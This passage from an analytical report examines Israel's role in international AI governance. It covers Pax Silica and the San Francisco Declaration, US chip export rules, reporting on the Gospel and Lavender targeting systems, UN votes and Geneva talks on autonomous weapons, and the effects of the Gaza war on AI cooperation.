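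The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the science on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Governments nominated experts to its advisory panel, and the first full edition, published in January 2025, lists Ziv Katzir of the Israel Innovation Authority as Israel's member. The panel gave advice, while Bengio and the independent writers decided the content. Katzir's role therefore shows that Israel contributed expertise to the summit process, but it does not commit the government to the report's findings. The report came out about a week before the Paris summit, so Israel was still involved in the safety work when it stayed off the Paris list.

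### From the Washington declaration to San Francisco

The United States launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025 to secure the supply chains that AI depends on, from minerals and chips to computing and energy. Israel, Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the founding declaration. Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026), an article in an Irish socialist paper, lists the same seven countries. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the group also aims to counter Chinese AI efforts.

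In January 2026 the United States and Israel signed a joint statement in Jerusalem on cooperation in AI and other critical technologies. India joined Pax Silica the following month, on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit. By August the group had 25 signatories, including the EU. The AI Opportunity Statement is a separate text, and it is unclear whether Israel also signed it.

On 15 November 2026 Israel also signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement on protecting technology. The photo caption in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) names ten signatories: the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. By that count, fewer than half of the group's members signed, and the EU did not. Qatar signed alongside Israel even though Israel had bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha, the Qatari capital, in September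 2025.

The signatories agreed to prevent leaks of sensitive knowledge, protect critical infrastructure and diversify their suppliers, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). The agreement covers hardware, software, know-how, energy, communications, logistics and data. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reported that five working groups will coordinate the work and that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. If the groups recommend common limits on exports or investment, for example, Israel would have to decide whether to change its own rules.

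"Security" has a different meaning here from the one it has in safety or human rights rules. Suppose an Israeli company wants to sell its facial recognition system abroad. Under human rights rules, the main concern is whether the system misidentifies the people it scans and whether they can complain. Under the aims of the San Francisco Declaration, the concern is whether the buyer could pass the technology to a rival state, or whether the company relies on a supplier that might cut it off. A sale that is acceptable under the declaration's aims could still harm the people scanned. The frontier safety work begun at Bletchley deals with a third concern, the danger from misuse or loss of control of the model itself.

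The Paris summit confined itself to civilian AI, but Askal, the head of the National AI Directorate, presented Israel's operational experience in defence and cyber security as part of what it brings to Pax Silica. At the Council of Europe, by contrast, critics cited Israel's military technology as a reason to question its signature.

### Access to chips and dependence on Washington

Israel had recent reason to worry about its access to American AI chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced American AI chips almost freely. Israel was in the middle group, where each country was limited to roughly 50,000 of the leading chips of that time through 2027, with a larger allowance if its government reached an agreement with Washington.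 The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

The cap would have mattered for the June 2026 program, which plans for 100,000 processing units, about double the basic allowance. The Trump administration dropped the rule seven months before Pax Silica was formed, so the group did not remove the cap. None of the commitments reported from San Francisco guarantees members any chips.

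Israel benefits less directly. Membership gives its officials regular contact with the US government, which controls exports of the most advanced chips, and helps them argue that Israel should be treated as a trusted partner if Washington sets new export limits. Israel was outside the favoured group in January 2025 but was among the founders of Pax Silica in December. This improved its standing, though a later US administration could reverse the gain.

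Askal answers the charge of dependence by arguing that no country can achieve technological sovereignty alone. He calls the alternative "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which members protect their capabilities together and rely less on outside suppliers. He also said the San Francisco Declaration would help ensure "Israel's technological leadership", and that Israel would take a leading role in protecting computing and energy infrastructure. He expressed these hopes the day after the agreement was signed, and there are no results yet to judge them by.

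The argument is stronger for dependence on China or on a single foreign factory than for dependence on the United States, which leads the group. Israel could diversify its suppliers among the members and still need American permission for the most important chips. The 2025 rule shows how quickly that permission can change. One administration set the cap and the next abandoned it within four months, although Israel's policy had hardly changed.

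Zamir-Yaffe was writing about Paris, ten months before Pax Silica began, but her criticism also applies to the group. She did not object to working with the United States, but she wanted Israel to decide first what it needed. She named access to chips and computing equipment as part of a proper strategy, and Pax Silica addresses that need better than the Paris statement could have. Her other demand, for a clear regulatory framework in Israel, is outside the group's remit.

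The National Program had set out both ambitions in a single objective in April 2025: to strengthen Israel's technological independence and to raise its strategic value to its allies, "with an emphasis on the US". The two aims can support each other while Israel has skills that the United States wants, such as chip design and cyber security. They would conflict if the United States asked Israel to give up a Chinese customer or supplier in return for continued access, and the Program does not indicate which aim would then come first.

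## Military AI, the United Nations and the Gaza war

The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence, and the Paris summit limited its statement to civilian AI. Governments discuss military AI mainly in the UN General Assembly, in weapons talks in Geneva and at a separate series of summits on AI in warfare. Israel has mostly declined to support new rules in these forums. Its reluctance began before the Gaza war, but the war made Israel's own use of AI part of the dispute.

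### The Gospel and Lavender

In early November 2023 the Israeli army said on its website that a system called the Gospel helped to produce targets quickly. Later that month +972 Magazine and Local Call, two linked news outlets, reported that the Gospel recommended buildings to bomb and had greatly increased the number of targets available.

In April 2024 the same outlets reported on Lavender, a system that by their account rated people instead of buildings. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

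The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. In both accounts, software supplied information to people who then approved strikes, but the accounts differ on how much those people relied on it. Outsiders cannot settle this, because the officers are anonymous and the army has not published its targeting records.

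On either account, the Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems, whereas autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore not cover either system, but general rules on military AI could. Israel has voted on both subjects.

### The Geneva talks and the law of war

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Israel is one of its 128 parties. Years before the Gaza war, Israel opposed negotiating a new treaty on autonomous weapons and urged other governments to keep an open mind about the weapons' possible benefits.

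Israel argues that the existing law of war is sufficient. That law already requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever the weapon. Using an autonomous weapon where it cannot meet these requirements is already illegal, and a ban could lead to more deaths if such weapons can meet them better than soldiers. Supporters of the technology also argue that it could react faster than people, make fewer mistakes and keep soldiers out of danger, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*.

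Advocates of new rules reply that existing law specifies what an attack must achieve but not how much control a person must keep. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a district for an hour and attack anyone carrying a rifle. The drone mistakes a man with a camera tripod for a gunman and kills him. The commander approved the mission but not that attack, the soldier who set up the drone never saw the man, and the company that wrote the software was not there. Existing law requires feasible precautions but does not state whether someone should have approved the individual strike. A new treaty could require this, or forbid such weapons from targeting people at all.

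Israel's argument has another weakness. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the clearest treaty duty to review whether new weapons are legal, but Israel has not joined it. Customary law still binds Israel, but lawyers disagree about whether it includes the same duty.

Pressure for a treaty grew in 2026. In August, International Committee of the Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric called for a legally binding instrument, as reported in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated the call in November and asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

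The Geneva talks made some progress. In September the Dutch foreign minister, whose country oversaw them, announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That is the convention's full membership, so it includes Israel. But agreeing on a definition does not commit a government to any particular restriction.

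At a week-long conference that ended on 21 November, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. As a compromise, the states agreed to develop rules within two years and left open whether they will be binding. Reuters attributed the weaker outcome to Russian opposition. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that activists criticised Russia and the United States in particular.

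Reuters reported that Israel opposed binding rules, although The Jerusalem Post wrote in a headline on the report that Israel opposed the talks themselves. The convention's members decide by consensus, so Israel could have blocked the two-year mandate, but it did not. It has therefore accepted more negotiation without accepting that a treaty should follow, which is consistent with its position before the war.

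### Votes in the General Assembly

Votes in the General Assembly provide a more exact record of states' positions than the Geneva talks, although the Assembly cannot impose rules on weapons. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes again in December.

| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
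| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Abstained | For |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For |
| Military AI, December 2024 | 159–2–5 | Did not vote against | For |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Not named in the UN summary | Not named in the UN summary |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Against |

Human Rights Watch (2024) lists Israel among the 11 countries that abstained on the first autonomous weapons resolution, along with China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against. A year later, according to Human Rights Watch, Israel abstained again, as did Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states. Abstaining was not a sign of diplomatic isolation, since several countries that feared a Russian attack also abstained.

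The 2025 resolution went further and called on the Geneva talks to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the First Committee approved it by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The UN catalogue entry for the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the final totals without naming countries, so it does not show whether Israel abstained for a third time or joined the opponents. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour, apparently from the committee vote of autumn 2026, but that total does not show how Israel voted either.

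The UN General Assembly first took up military AI as a whole in 2024. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), dates the first resolution to 24 December of that year. The subject includes decision-support systems, so it is more relevant to the reports about the Gospel and Lavender than the debate on autonomous weapons is. Only Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution, so Israel voted for it, abstained or missed the vote.

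In 2025 Israel voted against a UN resolution on military AI. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States, Russia, North Korea and Burundi also opposed it in the committee vote on 6 November. The United Nations recorded the same five opponents when the full Assembly voted in December.

The resolution only encouraged governments to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and set up three days of informal discussion in Geneva in 2026. The UN secretariat put the extra cost at about $78,000, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The Netherlands, which drafted the text with South Korea, told the committee that it did "not presume a fixed endpoint".

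The American delegate objected that the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over AI, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. Russia made nearly the opposite complaint, that the text promoted a Western idea of "responsible use". The two governments voted against the text for different reasons, so it is hard to infer Israel's reason from the list of opponents.

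Israel did not explain its vote at that meeting, although its delegate explained its position on two other resolutions. On one of these, about cyber security, the delegate said that governments should first agree on how existing law applies to cyberspace, and that there was "currently no need for any new legally binding instruments". This resembles Israel's argument about autonomous weapons. It would be a plausible objection to a treaty on military AI, but it does not explain why Israel voted against three days of discussion.

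The committee also voted on many of the paragraphs separately. No country voted against the two paragraphs that Russia had criticised for promoting the summits on responsible military AI. The most opposed paragraph, one of those setting up the Geneva discussions, received four votes against. The transcript does not name the countries, but at least one of the five that voted against the whole text did not vote against that paragraph.

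### Summits on military AI

The summits that Russia criticised are called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first in The Hague on 15–16 February 2023, almost eight months before the Gaza war began. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding call to action on the responsible use of military AI. Israel attended but did not endorse it.

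The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which about 60 countries endorsed. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in its 2026 yearbook that the hosts had postponed the third summit, planned for 2025. It took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China did not. It is unclear what Israel did at the second and third summits, so only the first provides evidence of its position.

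The United States also launched its own non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at the Hague summit. Governments that endorse it promise, for example, to review the legality of military AI, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Israel appears to have issued no statement of endorsement.

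### The war or Washington?

Israel's position before the war was already close to its later one. It had opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva and declined to endorse the text in The Hague. There is no pre-war General Assembly vote for comparison, because the First Committee did not vote on autonomous weapons until 1 November 2023, 25 days after the Hamas-led attack.

The timing of Israel's votes suggests that the war did not harden its position. A change would probably have appeared in 2024, when fighting continued all year and the Lavender reports drew attention to Israeli targeting. That December, Israel abstained in the vote on autonomous weapons, as it had a year earlier, and did not oppose the resolution on military AI. It did not vote against military AI discussions until November 2025, about four weeks after a ceasefire in Gaza.

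The timing fits a change in US policy better. The United States voted for the military AI resolution in 2024, under President Joe Biden, and against it in 2025, under President Donald Trump. Israel also joined the opponents in 2025. This is only a correlation. The 2025 text added the discussions in Geneva, and Israel may have opposed it for that reason, regardless of US policy.

Israel has not simply followed the United States, and for most of this period it was the more reluctant of the two. The United States endorsed the 2023 call to action and voted for the first two resolutions on autonomous weapons, while Israel did neither. In 2025 the United States moved towards Israel's position, which may have mattered mainly because it left Israel less isolated in voting against the resolution.

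The war may still have influenced Israeli officials in ways the votes do not show, since an army that has used AI heavily in combat has more reason to resist outside scrutiny of that use. But no public Israeli explanation of vote appears to link the country's position to Gaza.

### Civilian AI at the United Nations

Israel has been less resistant to UN work on civilian AI. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which covers only non-military uses. More than 120 other countries backed the text, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). Israel did not force a vote against the resolution, but that does not show it was one of the backers.

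In August 2025, again without a vote, the Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all UN members, and a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the opportunities and risks of AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's experts in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Israel did not join them, a further sign that it does not always vote with the United States.

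The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). At the second meeting, its co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priorities, so governments will have to reveal more about what they would accept. The United States has already signalled resistance. At a Security Council meeting on frontier AI in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift "toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Israel is not a member of the Security Council and has made no clear public statement of what it wants from the Dialogue.

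Israel is outside one important UN agreement on civilian AI, the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's 193 members adopted in November 2021. Israel and the United States had left UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, at the end of 2018 after accusing it of anti-Israel bias. Israel therefore did not take part in the adoption and does not have a member's duty to report on progress.

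Israel's absence from UNESCO makes fairly little practical difference, because the agency's recommendation on AI is not legally binding. Under it, however, governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, which is more specific than anything in the OECD principles. Critics of facial recognition at checkpoints in the West Bank can cite this as an international standard, but they cannot accuse Israel of breaking a promise it made at UNESCO. The United States rejoined the agency in 2023, then announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026. Israel stayed out throughout, and the Gaza war did not cause its absence.

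On 30 September 2026, 52 countries issued a statement on AI and antisemitism at the UN Human Rights Council. They warned that AI tools could spread antisemitic content, Holocaust denial and conspiracy theories at unprecedented speed, and called for stronger safeguards, transparency and human oversight. Austria, Czechia and Slovakia led the initiative and the World Jewish Congress promoted it, according to Arutz 7, the Hebrew edition of Israel National News.

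The subject is close to Israel's concerns, but Arutz 7 does not mention any Israeli role or list the 52 countries. Israel had announced in February 2025 that it would stop taking part in the Human Rights Council, which it accuses of bias. Israel may have supported the statement or left the matter to friendly governments.

### Effects on cooperation

The war has had some documented effects on international cooperation with Israel over AI. On 5 April 2024, two days after the Lavender reports, the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on Gaza by 28 votes to 6, with 13 abstentions. Its many concerns included the use of AI to aid military decisions that might contribute to international crimes. Guterres said the same day that he was deeply troubled by reports that the Israeli army was using AI to identify targets. The resolution and his remarks put Israel's targeting systems on the UN's agenda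 but created no new obligations for the country.

A European Commission proposal could have had a more material effect. Israel takes part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, as an associated country. On 28 July 2025 the Commission proposed suspending Israeli companies' access to the part that funds start-ups, citing the humanitarian situation in Gaza. It singled out technologies with possible military uses, including drones, cyber security and AI. Under the proposal, Israeli universities could have continued to join research projects.

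The proposal needed a qualified majority of EU governments. It did not get one that summer, when Germany and Italy were among those unwilling to support it, and there appears to be no record of its adoption since. It therefore threatened Israel's funding but, as far as the record shows, did not reduce it. Some European researchers may also have avoided Israeli partners because of the war, but showing this would require evidence from applications and grants.

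In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said that its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. The company was enforcing its own contract at a time when no international AI agreement could be enforced against Israel.

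The war also caused disputes at AI conferences. In July 2025 Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, was due to speak at AI for Good, a summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency in Geneva. She said the organisers pressed her shortly before her talk to remove material about Israel and Gaza. The dispute did not affect Israel's right to attend.
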